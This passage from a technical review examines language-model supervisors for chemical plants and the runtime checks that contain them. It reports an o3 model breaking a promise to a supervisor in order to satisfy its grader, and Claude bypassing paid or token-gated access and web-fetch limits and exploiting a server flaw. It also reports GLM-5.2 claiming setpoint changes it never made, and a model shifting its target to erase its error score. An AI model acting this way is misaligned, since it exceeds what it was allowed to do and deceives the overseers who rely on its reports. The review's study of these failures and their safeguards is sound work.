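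This conflict was easy to find because both agents named the same quantity and gave exact times. A short conventional program could have compared their statements once somebody had put them in a common form. A conflict in the reactor example would be harder to find. A maintenance planner might register that the catalyst must last 600 days, and the supervisor that it will maximise earnings minus energy cost. Neither statement includes a load, so the layer would need a process model that predicts both the load of 125 tonnes and its effect on the catalyst. Xia names the same dependence on precise digital models as a limitation of his own language-model framework.

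The proof of concept also does not establish how reliably the language model translates goals. Markaj and colleagues recorded its translations so that others could reproduce the result, and they plan to have operators confirm each one. They have not yet connected the layer to real controllers or worked out how it should establish an agent's identity. They also have not built the part that would infer a goal from what the equipment is doing. That part would help most with limits whose reasons nobody remembers.

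### Separate agents and shared resources

Exposing a conflict doesn't mean that anyone will resolve it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With the language model Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. A team whose agents could message each other achieved 30 per cent, and a team whose agents could not achieved 7 per cent. As teams grew, a larger share of the agents never acted.

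Agents often failed even when the necessary information was available. In a simulated clinic where facts about urgent patients arrived over several calls, some agent eventually had every relevant fact for 80 per cent of the patients whom the Opus 5 team failed to book properly. In another setting, personal assistants placed a group order that had to respect one user's special request. Across four models, the agent placing the order had almost always been sent the request, but had it in view when it ordered only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 cases, while simply rerunning them fixed 46 per cent. A similar block might be worth adding to the layer that Markaj and colleagues propose, since an agent could otherwise act before reading a warning.

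The closest parallel in a plant is several supervisors drawing on the same steam or cooling water. The percentages probably won't apply there, because the agents in these trials served people with different wishes, while a plant usually has one owner who can rank its units in advance. Ranking also helped in the trials. In a queue for software changes, teams with a leader and a stated order of priority achieved 97 per cent of the best possible value, more than the single agent did. The results should apply more directly to an industrial park where several companies share a boiler house and no single manager can rank their needs.

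### Learning to satisfy the grader

A learning system usually receives a broad objective as a score, and it may learn to pursue whatever earns the score instead of the purpose behind it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences.

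Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool in a coding task that it would fail if it kept the promise. A version from late in training broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if its documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9 per cent of the time if they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The model's behaviour came to depend much more on what the grader supposedly rewarded as training went on, although the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

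This mechanism requires a model that can represent its grader, so it doesn't apply to the valve controller at Yokkaichi, although that controller could still exploit a flaw in its reward function. It could apply to a language-model supervisor trained on scores from a plant simulator, but Højmark and colleagues did not test one. As an easy precaution, an owner can leave some measurements out of the score, such as laboratory tests of catalyst activity, and check whether they get worse as the score improves.

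### Working around a restriction

Limits on an objective help only if the system stays within them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's language model, went beyond its limits. Claude reached data that a website had placed behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

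Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than some earlier incidents in cybersecurity exercises. It found that in those incidents the models never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercises, and in some cases tried to stop the task, but still took harmful actions along the way. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

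The October report describes individual cases but gives no rates, so a plant owner can't use it to estimate how often a supervisor would do something similar. How many ways a supervisor has around a restriction depends on what it can access. The model in Rosenthal's simulation had few, because it could submit only two composition targets. A supervisor that can run programs on a plant computer has many more. If its usual tool blocks an increase in the reactor's load, it might get the same result by editing the feed schedule. Engineers should therefore enforce the limit in the equipment that receives the commands, so that it applies whichever method the supervisor uses.

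### Whether anyone can write a complete objective

Advocates of better specification can point out that each omission is correctable once people find it. A reactor has a finite number of parts that wear out and materials that cost money, and engineers already have methods, such as hazard studies, for listing them. The team in the chiller trials corrected its constraints this way and still saved energy.

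Critics can point to the same trials, because the team found some faults only by running the buildings. They can also argue that an optimiser makes omissions more harmful. While people kept the reactor near 100 tonnes, leaving the price of catalyst out of the objective did no harm. The supervisor then moved to a load that operators had always avoided, where the omission mattered most. If the manager limits the load, the temperature becomes the next problem.

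In the reactor example, the omission costs 36 dollars a day at 105 tonnes and 941 dollars a day at 125. The second load is five times as far from the usual one, but the loss is 26 times as large, because small changes around a good setting make little difference. This suggests that a designer who doubts that the objective is complete could keep the supervisor within a few per cent of normal operation, and widen the range only while measurements outside the objective stay acceptable.

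Such caution can rule out some of the best settings, which lie outside people's habits, as Google's cooling controller showed. The approach also assumes that people were already running the plant sensibly and that harm increases gradually, but a catalyst might fail outright above a certain temperature, without warning.

Any objective broad enough to be useful will probably leave something out. If the system wears out a catalyst as a result, the owner can correct the objective afterward. But to prevent damage that nobody can undo, the plant needs a limit that holds even when the objective is wrong.

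## Whether a language model supervises a plant better than fixed rules

Limits can keep a language model from wrecking a plant, but the owner has a reason to install one only if it supervises the plant better than conventional controls do. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) makes the most direct comparison so far, running both through the same disturbances on a simulated chemical plant.

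### A plant with two protections switched off

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant, based on an industrial process, that control engineers have used to compare methods since 1993. Gases react to form liquid products, a condenser and separator collect the liquid, a compressor returns unreacted gas to the reactor, and a stripping column purifies the product. The plant has 41 measurements and 12 valves or other inputs to adjust, and it is unstable without control. It shuts down automatically if the reactor reaches a pressure of 3,000 kPa or a temperature of 175°C, or if any of three vessels becomes too full or too empty.

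The published control scheme for this plant includes composition trims and override loops in addition to its ordinary loops. The composition trims correct the mix of reactants to keep the product at the ordered grade, and the override loops cut production as the plant nears a limit. Alhazmi ran the plant with both switched on (full control) and with both switched off (reduced control). The language models supervised the plant under reduced control.

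In five of the thirteen scenarios, reduced control can cope with the disturbance, so the right response is to leave the plant alone. In another five, the disturbance always causes a high-pressure trip under reduced control, while full control keeps the plant running. In the last three, the operator orders a change of product grade that reduced control can't follow. Each controller ran every scenario three times with different measurement noise, for a total of 39 runs of 48 simulated hours each.

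The models had no control over the valves. Each time the software called on a model, it could take one of these actions:

| Permitted action | Details |
|---|---|
| Change a setpoint | One of nine, within a set range and a maximum step |
| Switch on the trims or the overrides | The model can't switch them off again during the run |
| Run a written procedure | Cut production by 25 or 50 per cent, lower the pressure, or go to the lowest stable rate |
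| Do nothing | The loops carry on as they are |
| Shut down in an orderly way | Counts as a failure |

The software called the model when a new alarm sounded and at periodic checks, up to twelve times a run. The model received a summary of alarms, trends and the distance to each limit, and could test an action on a simulator before proposing it. It also had to choose a cause from twelve labels. A validator then checked the proposed action against fixed limits. If the action changed a setpoint or switched on the trims or overrides, the validator also simulated the next six hours with and without it. Accepted actions took effect after three simulated minutes.

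Alhazmi tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Sonnet-5, the last at two levels of reasoning effort (how much computation the model may use before it answers). None had any training on the plant.

| Controller | Trips in 39 runs | Runs in which it named the right cause at least once | Actions per run | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced control | 15 | – | – | – |
| Full control | 0 | – | – | – |
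| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 0 | 33 | 2.54 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 1 | 32 | 2.82 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 30 | 3.64 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 29 | 1.85 | $0.07 |

All four configurations clearly beat reduced control, and none differed measurably from full control. The cheapest did as well as the most expensive one, which suggests that the summary, the list of actions and the instructions mattered more than the choice of model.

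### Simple rules kept the plant running too

Reduced control is a weak baseline because it lacks two parts that the model is allowed to switch on. Alhazmi also tested a short table of rules, with the same summary, actions and validator as the models. The rules cut production when the pressure became critical, switched on the standing protections when alarms persisted, and adjusted the matching setpoint when a level alarm sounded. Alhazmi took them from general practice in responding to alarms and didn't tune them to the scenarios. They prevented a trip in all 15 dangerous runs.

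On the study's main measure, the best language models did no better than fixed rules. Alhazmi accepts this but argues that their reasoning improved diagnosis. Sonnet-5 at high effort named the right cause in all 15 dangerous runs, while the rules did so in 2.

The scoring somewhat overstates the models' accuracy. A run counted as correct if the model named the right cause on any of its calls, even if it later changed its diagnosis, and the final diagnoses were less accurate. If only one of the twelve labels were correct, a program that picked a label at random on each of twelve calls would name the right one at least once in about 65 per cent of runs. Fifteen out of fifteen is still much better than guessing. But the rules were never meant to diagnose faults, so a fairer comparison would be with statistical fault diagnosis, which researchers have developed on this same simulated plant for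 decades.

A correct diagnosis is useful even if the plant would have kept running without it, because it tells the maintenance crew what to repair. It may also affect which protection a supervisor chooses. In the hardest scenario, the mix of reactants went wrong while the plant was producing more than usual. At low effort, Sonnet-5 incorrectly diagnosed a sticking valve. It switched on the overrides and kept correcting setpoints, but the disturbance continued, and the plant tripped after 11.6 hours because the stripper was too full. At high effort, under the same conditions, it identified the imbalance and switched on the composition trims. It also cut production in stages because it predicted that the trims would upset the vessel levels at first. The plant ran for the full 48 hours.

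That is only one pair of runs, and Alhazmi didn't repeat them. The models' answers vary between attempts, so a second attempt at low effort might have succeeded. The rules also got through this scenario, and they rarely named a cause.

### A fifth less feed for a slightly wider margin

The models ran the plant more cautiously than full control did, which lowered output. In the dangerous scenarios, Sonnet-5 at high effort fed the plant about 19 per cent less reactant than full control did. Peak reactor pressure averaged 2,774 kPa instead of 2,797, which left about a tenth more room below the trip limit. An owner would probably not give up a fifth of the feed for that extra margin.

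The model was following instructions that strictly ranked safety first, then equipment, keeping the plant running, quality and finally economics, so a small gain in safety outweighed any loss of product. Full control, however, was tuned with this plant's economics in mind. Alhazmi suggests telling the model to restore production once the plant is safe. That might close much of the gap, but the study didn't test it.

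### Acting when nothing needed doing

Across the four configurations, doing nothing was the right response in 60 runs. The model intervened in 42 of them, although it was instructed to show restraint when a disturbance would correct itself. Only one of those 42 runs ended in a trip.

That run began with random changes in feed composition, which reduced control can handle. Reactor pressure was normal, and nothing was approaching a limit, but GLM-5.2 diagnosed several simultaneous faults. It switched on the overrides, cut production, switched on the trims and moved setpoints. These actions changed the flows into and out of the vessels, and the levels became unstable. The validator passed each action because it checked them one at a time and looked only six hours ahead, while the problem took longer to develop. After 16.5 hours the stripper had drained to its lower limit and the plant tripped.

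GLM-5.2's other trip also came from doing too much, though this scenario did require action. The model correctly diagnosed an upset in the feed composition and switched on the trims. It then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed, which hadn't happened, and the setpoint changes it made in response overfilled the stripper.

Alhazmi describes the other 41 unnecessary interventions as inconsequential, but only in the sense that they didn't trip the plant. An unneeded production cut still costs money. One trip in 60 runs isn't especially rare either, since a plant that had one such disturbance a week would trip needlessly about once a year.

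Language models show the same tendency in tasks unrelated to plants. *To Call or Not to Call*, by Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), tested six models on deciding whether a request needed a software tool. The models were good at recognising when they needed one but much worse at recognising when they didn't. Shi and colleagues traced this to a built-in bias towards calling the tool, which remained even when the model's internal signals for and against calling it were balanced. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), 16 models held back in 45 to 79 per cent of the runs where they should have. Every model's most common failure was to act after seeing the evidence against acting.

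The tendency matters more in a plant because disturbances that correct themselves are routine. Engineers can write a rule so that its condition is rarely met and it stays inactive the rest of the time, whereas a language model makes a new judgement every time the software calls it. A designer can reduce the problem by calling the model less often, for example only when a simple program predicts that the control loops will not correct a disturbance, but that program then does part of the supervisor's job.

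### A missing line in the summary

In one of the grade-change scenarios, the operator lowers the target from 54 to 40 mol%, and nothing else disturbs the plant. Sonnet-5 did nothing in any of the three runs. The product settled 13.6 mol% from its target, so the grade had hardly changed.

The model could have calculated the deviation from its summary, which listed the target next to the measured grade. For the safety limits, the software had already done the subtraction and estimated how long the plant would take to reach each limit. When Alhazmi added a line giving the deviation from the target in the same form, the model switched on the trims in every run.

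| Grade change | Error without the new line | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| 54 to 40 mol% | 13.6 mol% | 0.2 mol% |
| 54 to 65 mol% | 0.4 mol% | 0.4 mol% |
| 54 to 40 mol%, with another disturbance | 0.2 mol% | 0.2 mol% |

The third row is odd because the model corrected the same grade change without help when there was also a disturbance. Perhaps the disturbance made it check more closely, but the study doesn't show whether it did.

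Alhazmi concludes that the content of the summary was the limiting factor. This weakens one of the main arguments for reasoning supervisors, that they can handle situations nobody listed. An engineer had to work out that the model would overlook a missed target unless the summary stated the deviation. With the same knowledge, the engineer could have written a rule that switches on the trims whenever the grade stays more than 1 mol% off target for an hour. The correction was also tested on the three scenarios where the omission had appeared, so there may be other omissions that these scenarios don't reveal.

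### Removing the validator

To test whether the model relied on the validator to reject bad proposals until it happened on a good one, Alhazmi ran Sonnet-5 at high effort through all 39 runs again, first without the six-hour simulation and then with no validator at all. The plant stayed within its limits every time. In the original runs, the simulation had never rejected anything, and the fixed limits had rejected only three proposals, all at or just beyond the permitted values. Without the validator, the model carried out those three proposals and the plant still didn't trip.

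This is good evidence that Sonnet-5's results didn't depend on the validator, but it shows little about a validator's value because there was almost nothing to catch. The fixed limits rejected 27 proposals from GLM-5.2, the model with the most trips, and Alhazmi didn't run that model without them. The restricted list of actions also stayed in place throughout, so even the unchecked model couldn't move a valve directly.

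### How far the result extends

With no trips in 39 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That limit is optimistic because the three runs of each scenario differ only in measurement noise and the model's chance variations. Counting scenarios instead of runs raises it to about 21 per cent. The study shows that these models managed this set of problems, but not that any of them is reliable enough to be left unattended.

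The model may also have had better information than a real plant could provide. Alhazmi's paper gives two accounts of the simulator that the model and the validator both use. In one, the simulator starts from a state estimated from the plant's measurements and has no information about the disturbance. In the other, it is given the active disturbance, which gives its predictions an advantage, and the full benchmark has yet to test estimates based on measurements alone. It is safest to treat the results as an upper bound, obtained with nearly perfect information about the plant. Because the model and the validator share the simulator, an error in it could also mislead both.

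The scenarios favour any supervisor that can switch on a ready-made protection. The trims, overrides and written procedures can resolve all of them, so they don't test the situations where reasoning ought to help most. Alhazmi says this harder test is still to come, along with a test on a second process. The study also didn't include a comparison with human operators.

The other 2026 trials on simulated chemical plants only partly answer this question. *OperAItor* found that small language models with validators prevented many plant stops, but its baseline was an unsupervised plant. Rosenthal compared a language model with well-tuned conventional controllers on a distillation column.

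### Later trials and real equipment

The later trial closest to industrial practice took place at a Korean research institute, on commercial equipment that dries air for a test chamber. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) asked language models to raise either the humidity or the temperature in the chamber to a target band by changing one setpoint. The models succeeded in 12 of 14 live runs. Both failures were on the temperature task and began with the chamber warmer than usual after other experiments, so the target may have been out of reach.

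The models' conduct was less impressive than their results. A fixed safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen of these named a setpoint that the run didn't allow, partly because the experimenters hadn't told the models which setpoint they could use. In at least four runs, a model reported setpoint changes it had never made. In one, GLM-5.2 issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back. When it detected that the setpoint hadn't moved, it attributed this to the plant. A fixed rule can also fail to act, but it won't produce a false report of having acted. Joo and Kim recommend relying on the safety layer's log instead of the model's account.

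They also found that, on separate reading and diagnosis tasks, knowledge of the plant mattered more than the size of the model. A model with 9 billion parameters and a description of the equipment in its prompt scored higher than one with about 750 billion parameters and no description. Lessons from past incidents helped when they were in the prompt but not when they were in a searchable journal, which the models opened in only about 5 of 80 trials. As in Alhazmi's experience with the missing line, the models' performance depended heavily on the information people had given them.

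Joo and Kim did not test a conventional controller alongside the models. An ordinary control loop can raise a temperature by changing one setpoint, so the trial shows that a language model can operate real equipment, but not that it should replace the loop.

In *A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026) let a language model set a pump's speed directly. The pump drove a tiny generator with output targets of up to 12 milliwatts. The model handled 455 requests in 54 minutes with an average error of 0.41 milliwatts, and a larger model halved the error. Each decision took about seven seconds, while a conventional control loop using the same sensors could have made 70 corrections in that time. Lee and colleagues compared the model with others trained for a single system, not with a conventional control loop, and they tested only normal operation.

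A water-tank experiment in *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) suggests that language models are poorly suited to direct control. A model that controlled the tank directly failed to regulate it. When the model instead adjusted the gains of conventional control loops, it improved their response in normal conditions, but its adjustments became irregular when a sensor drifted.

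The largest reported saving comes from an office where a language model controlled the air conditioning. *ThermoLLM* (2026) reports 47.9 per cent less energy use and 26.3 per cent less dissatisfaction with comfort than the baseline. The trial lasted about seven and a half weeks over two periods, according to a review, *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026). Much of this saving may come from a wasteful baseline. The DeepMind and Trane trials, where engineers tuned the conventional controller beforehand, saved 9 and 13 per cent.

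The strongest hint that language models might beat older methods comes from farming. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna managed a simulated wheat crop for 241 days, deciding when to water and fertilise it. It did about as well as a reinforcement-learning policy in the weather and soil on which that policy had trained. In a different place, year and soil, it did substantially better and used only a fraction of the water and fertiliser. It needed no retraining, which is the advantage that supporters of reasoning supervisors expect. But a policy trained for one place is easy to beat in another, and a wheat crop allows a day for each decision, which an industrial plant may not.

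These trials make it more credible that a language model can run physical equipment under tight limits. They don't change the main result of Alhazmi's comparison, because none of the trials on physical equipment compared the model with good conventional supervision under identical faults.

### The comparison that would settle it

A fair test would run the language model and the fixed rules on top of the same full conventional control system, with the same summary, permitted actions and validator. Engineers would spend as many hours on the rules as on the model's prompt and software, and the rules would include a standard method of fault diagnosis. People who had worked on neither supervisor would choose the test situations, including many that need no action and some that no ready-made protection can resolve.

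Each supervisor could also decline a situation and call an operator. This matters because a system can avoid mistakes by handing over everything difficult. Researchers would therefore report two figures,

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{H}{N},\qquad \text{risk}=\frac{F}{H}$$

where *N* is the number of situations, *H* the number that the supervisor handles without calling anyone, and *F* the number of those that end in a trip or other serious loss. Deciding correctly to do nothing counts as handling a situation. Suppose that out of 200 situations the rules handle 120 and fail in 2, a risk of 1.7 per cent. If the model handles 170 and fails in 3, its risk is about the same and it has earned authority over the extra 50. If it fails in 10, its risk is 5.9 per cent and it has only been bolder. The owner should compare production and needless interventions as well, since a supervisor could keep its risk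 low by running the plant at half speed.

The test would need far more than thirteen scenarios. Only scenarios in which one supervisor succeeds and the other fails can show a difference between them. The statistical test that Alhazmi used requires at least six such scenarios, all in favour of the same supervisor, to show a difference at the usual 5 per cent level. There were none between the best models and full control. If only one of the two supervisors, a language model or a good set of rules, succeeds in one scenario out of twenty, researchers would need about 120 scenarios to expect six that separate them, and more if some of the six favour the rules.

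## Whether automatic checks can contain bad decisions

Testing a supervisor properly can take more than a hundred scenarios, and the owner has to repeat much of the work whenever the model changes. Many engineers who favour broad objectives would rather put a simpler mechanism between the supervisor and the plant, and verify that instead. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that engineers can verify such a mechanism once and then replace the controller behind it as often as they like. They add that the mechanism increases confidence in a system, but engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

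### A trusted controller at the boundary

The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, runs two controllers side by side. A complex one operates the plant, and a simple, thoroughly verified one takes over if the plant gets too close to a limit. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a highly optimised main controller and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's envelope.

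The hard part is deciding when to switch. Suppose the column's off-grade distillate runs into a holding tank that overflows at 5 metres and has its outlet shut. The supervisor sets the inlet valve, and the trusted controller can only close it. Closing the valve too quickly would cause a damaging pressure surge, so each minute of closing slows the rise by at most *a* = 0.1 metres per minute. If the level is rising at *v* metres per minute when the valve starts to close, it will rise by a further

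$$\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops. A tank at 4.5 metres has not overflowed, but whether it will depends on *v*. At 0.2 metres per minute the level stops at 4.7 metres. At 0.4 it is already too late, because the level will reach 5.3. The trusted controller's recoverable states are those from which it can always keep the plant within its limits.

The software also checks the tank only at intervals. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a rule for this: work out what happens if the supervisor's command runs for one interval and the trusted controller acts from then on. If the supervisor wants to leave the valve alone for *τ* minutes at level *h*, the software allows it only if

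$$h + v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le 5$$

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut, which is to ignore the command and shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the plant could move in one interval. For the tank, this means assuming the supervisor is about to open the valve as fast as possible. The table uses a one-minute interval and assumes the valve opens and closes at the same speed.

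| Rate of rise | Highest recoverable level | Switching level if the valve stays still | Switching level for the worst command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/min | 4.95 m | 4.85 m | 4.65 m |
| 0.2 m/min | 4.80 m | 4.60 m | 4.30 m |
| 0.4 m/min | 4.20 m | 3.80 m | 3.30 m |

At the fastest rate, the shortcut leaves the top third of the tank unused. Infrequent checks also reduce the usable space. With five minutes between checks, the software would have to block any decision to leave the valve unchanged above 3.8 metres, even if the level were rising at 0.2 metres per minute.

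The guarantee holds only if the trusted controller, the switching software and the valve all work. If the valve closes at half the expected speed, a tank at 4.8 metres and rising at 0.2 will overflow. Engineers can find a tank's recoverable region with a line of algebra, but a column is harder because it has dozens of interacting levels and compositions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which designers either spend more computing time while the system runs or accept a smaller region than the plant could safely use.

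*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that does not require proving the backup controller safe in advance. Software checks each plan while the system is running, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. If a new plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed.

The best-known automatic check to succeed in service is the US Air Force's automatic ground-collision system, which Hobbs and colleagues describe. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers ranked "do no harm" as the first requirement, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third.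 One pilot had warned that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

Rolling level and pulling up is nearly always the right way for an F-16 to avoid the ground, but few plants have a response that is so reliably right. On a column, cutting the steam relieves high pressure but also spoils the product and upsets the levels.

### Changing a command as little as possible

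Simplex replaces the supervisor's command completely. An action filter changes it only as much as it has to. If *u*ₛ is the supervisor's command, the filter applies the command *u* that solves

$$\min_u\ \lVert u-u_s\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to the next state being recoverable}$$

Suppose the tank is at 4.7 metres and rising at 0.2 metres per minute, and the supervisor wants to leave the valve alone. The rule forbids this because the level could reach 5.1 metres. Simplex would start closing the valve at full speed, which would slow the rise to 0.10 metres per minute after a minute. A filter would slow it to about 0.156, the fastest rate from which the trusted controller could still stop the level at 5 metres. Filters also avoid the abrupt switching that wears out valves, but they require more computation.

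*A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (Roullier, Chevet and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter tested on a real 23-tonne loader under production conditions. The machine has no sensors for its gear or hydraulic pressures, so nobody can model it exactly. A learned controller follows speed commands. Four times a second, the filter predicts the path of both halves of the articulated machine and corrects the commands if either would cross a limit. A safety margin covers the prediction error. Earlier filters changed each command as little as possible but could let the machine drift off its route afterwards. This one also penalises distance from the planned path, so the loader returns to its route after avoiding an obstacle.

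### Simulation, and the protection behind it

If nobody can calculate the recoverable region, software can simulate each proposal before the plant carries it out. On Rosenthal's column, the software simulates the next thirty minutes from the plant's current state, using the two composition targets the language model proposed. If the simulation violates any of nine limits on purities, liquid levels, flows and valve ranges, the software blocks the proposal, keeps the last accepted targets and records which limit was violated and by how much.

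The safety instrumented system makes no predictions, so forecasting errors don't affect it. But it acts late and usually stops production. The simulated plant in *OperAItor* has eleven protective interlocks, six of which stop the plant. They respond to the true state of the process, and the AI agents can't change or bypass them. Even so, an interlock that signals a vent to open fully has no effect if the vent is stuck.

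Designers normally use several of these mechanisms together. The trip prevents the accident, and the earlier checks are meant to make trips rare.

### A language model on a distillation column

Rosenthal ran the column with model predictive control alone, with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash choosing the predictive controller's targets, and with the simulation check added. The specification was 99 per cent light material in the distillate and 1 per cent in the bottoms. The score adds up the gap between product and specification over time, so lower is better. These are the 95th-percentile errors across 16 operating points, without the check:

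| Task | Predictive control alone | Language model choosing the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the specification from an unusual starting point | 162.1 | 58.6 |
| Hold the specification during a disturbance | 0.38 | 3.90 |

The language model's error was about a third as large on the first task and ten times as large on the second. Rosenthal attributes this to the predictive controller's linear approximation of the column. The approximation fits badly far from the usual conditions, where a supervisor that revises the targets as it goes can help, but it fits well close to the specification, where changing the targets mostly does harm.

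The language model's advantage on the first task is less certain than its loss on the second. Rosenthal didn't test a predictive controller with a nonlinear model or one with scheduled gains, either of which might have closed the gap. About half of the language model's runs on the first task collapsed. A second model, Nemotron-3-Super, finished only 33 of 800 runs on that task, too few to confirm the advantage. Nemotron was also worse than predictive control during disturbances, though by a factor of about two instead of ten.

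Rosenthal also tried the language model above simple control loops, with no predictive controller, at the usual operating point. This setup did worse on every disturbance than the same loops with fixed targets.

### When the model followed the plant

Some of the worst errors occurred when the language model stopped holding to its specification. At one operating point, a 20 per cent rise in feed made the bottoms less pure. In 6 of 10 runs, the model changed its target to match the disturbed composition. The column drifted further, and the model moved the target again. In one example, the bottoms reached 69 per cent light material, against a specification of 1 per cent. At another operating point, in 5 of 10 runs, the model lowered the distillate target as purity fell, until the column collapsed.

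The prompt had told the model to minimise accumulated error but hadn't made clear that error meant deviation from the operator's specification. If the model can change the target, the easiest way to remove the error is to set the target to whatever the column is producing. Rosenthal added one clarifying instruction to the prompt, and the behaviour disappeared from all 20 runs at the two operating points.

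| First operating point, 10 runs each | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, no check | 6.40 | 11.46 |
| Original prompt, simulation check | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Clearer prompt, no check | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The improved prompt worked better than the automatic check, but someone had to discover the failure before they could write that prompt. The check cut the largest error by more than 90% and didn't depend on anyone having found the failure first.

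The model's early changes to the target were small, and the software accepted each one because thirty minutes at the new target broke no limit. When the software blocked a later proposal, it returned to the last accepted target, which had already drifted, so the column stayed off specification for the rest of the hour.

### A specification that sits on a limit

In a larger set of 250 runs, 50 of them without the check for comparison, the software blocked 590 proposals. Only a few dozen of these were related to the drift. The software blocked 534 because the distillate's specification, 99 per cent, was also the upper purity limit. After a disturbance, the regulatory layer settled up to 0.063 percentage points above that limit, so the simulated copy broke it even when the language model had proposed exactly the right target.

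| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a poor target with the specification | 318 |
| Replaced the specification with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, because there was no earlier accepted target to fall back on | 51 |

Fifty of the runs that ended were at a single operating point, where the language model had behaved well without the check. With the check, none of those runs got past the first decision. A slightly over-pure product wastes some energy but isn't dangerous, so the check ruled out operating under a condition that was safe.

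The 318 useful blocks are harder to interpret. At the usual operating point, in three of the five test conditions, the software blocked 11 of the model's 12 proposals and held the column at its specification. Errors were no higher than without the check, and after a 20 per cent fall in feed the check reduced the median error from 0.198 to 0.061. But by then the language model was no longer influencing the column, so a fixed setpoint would have done just as well.

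Rosenthal's main proposal is to set the target inside the limit by more than the control layer overshoots. A target of 98.9 per cent would leave a margin of 0.1 percentage points, which covers every overshoot in these runs. Rosenthal has not tested this yet. The software also needs a safe default for the first decision, since a real plant can't simply end the run.

### Five ways of checking twenty faults

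*OperAItor* compares different checks on one simulated acetone plant with a reactor and a distillation column. Ten scenarios contain a single fault, such as a failed pump or a leak, and ten combine two or three. With nobody supervising, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios, and losses totaled $399,080 compared with running without faults. An assumed charge of $20,000 per stop accounts for $360,000 of that.

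Four language models then took turns as supervisor. Every command had to be valid, and beyond that the models ran with one of five arrangements:

- no further check
- a second call to the same language model, acting as a judge
- a thirty-minute simulation
- written rules on evidence, authority and operating procedure
- the written rules plus a simulation

Each cell gives the number of stops, with the remaining loss in thousands of dollars in brackets. In the first column of results, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the other columns, the models normally made one decision per fault.

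| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 (220) | 7 (166) | 7 (164) | 7 (164) | 13 (290) |
| Language-model judge | 11 (264) | 6 (154) | 7 (164) | 7 (164) | 15 (329) |
| Simulation | 5 (139) | 7 (167) | 7 (165) | 7 (165) | 12 (268) |
| Written rules | 5 (140) | 5 (134) | 8 (190) | 7 (164) | 7 (164) |
| Rules and simulation | 6 (162) | 7 (162) | 7 (161) | 7 (161) | 9 (202) |

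Most of the improvement came from having a supervisor at all. Even with the worst combination, the plant stopped less often than it did with no supervisor. The checks made little difference with Qwen3 and Mistral, but they mattered more when GPT-5 nano could act repeatedly or when the model was weak. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance.

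The judge did worse than no check in two of the five columns. With repeated decisions, it approved some commands that led to trips and rejected others that might have helped. This isn't surprising, since the judge was the same language model that had proposed the commands, and it couldn't test what they would do.

When the reflux drum was leaking, GPT-5 nano without a check lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes with no supervisor. With the simulation check, the model instead cut the feed and raised the temperature setpoint, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

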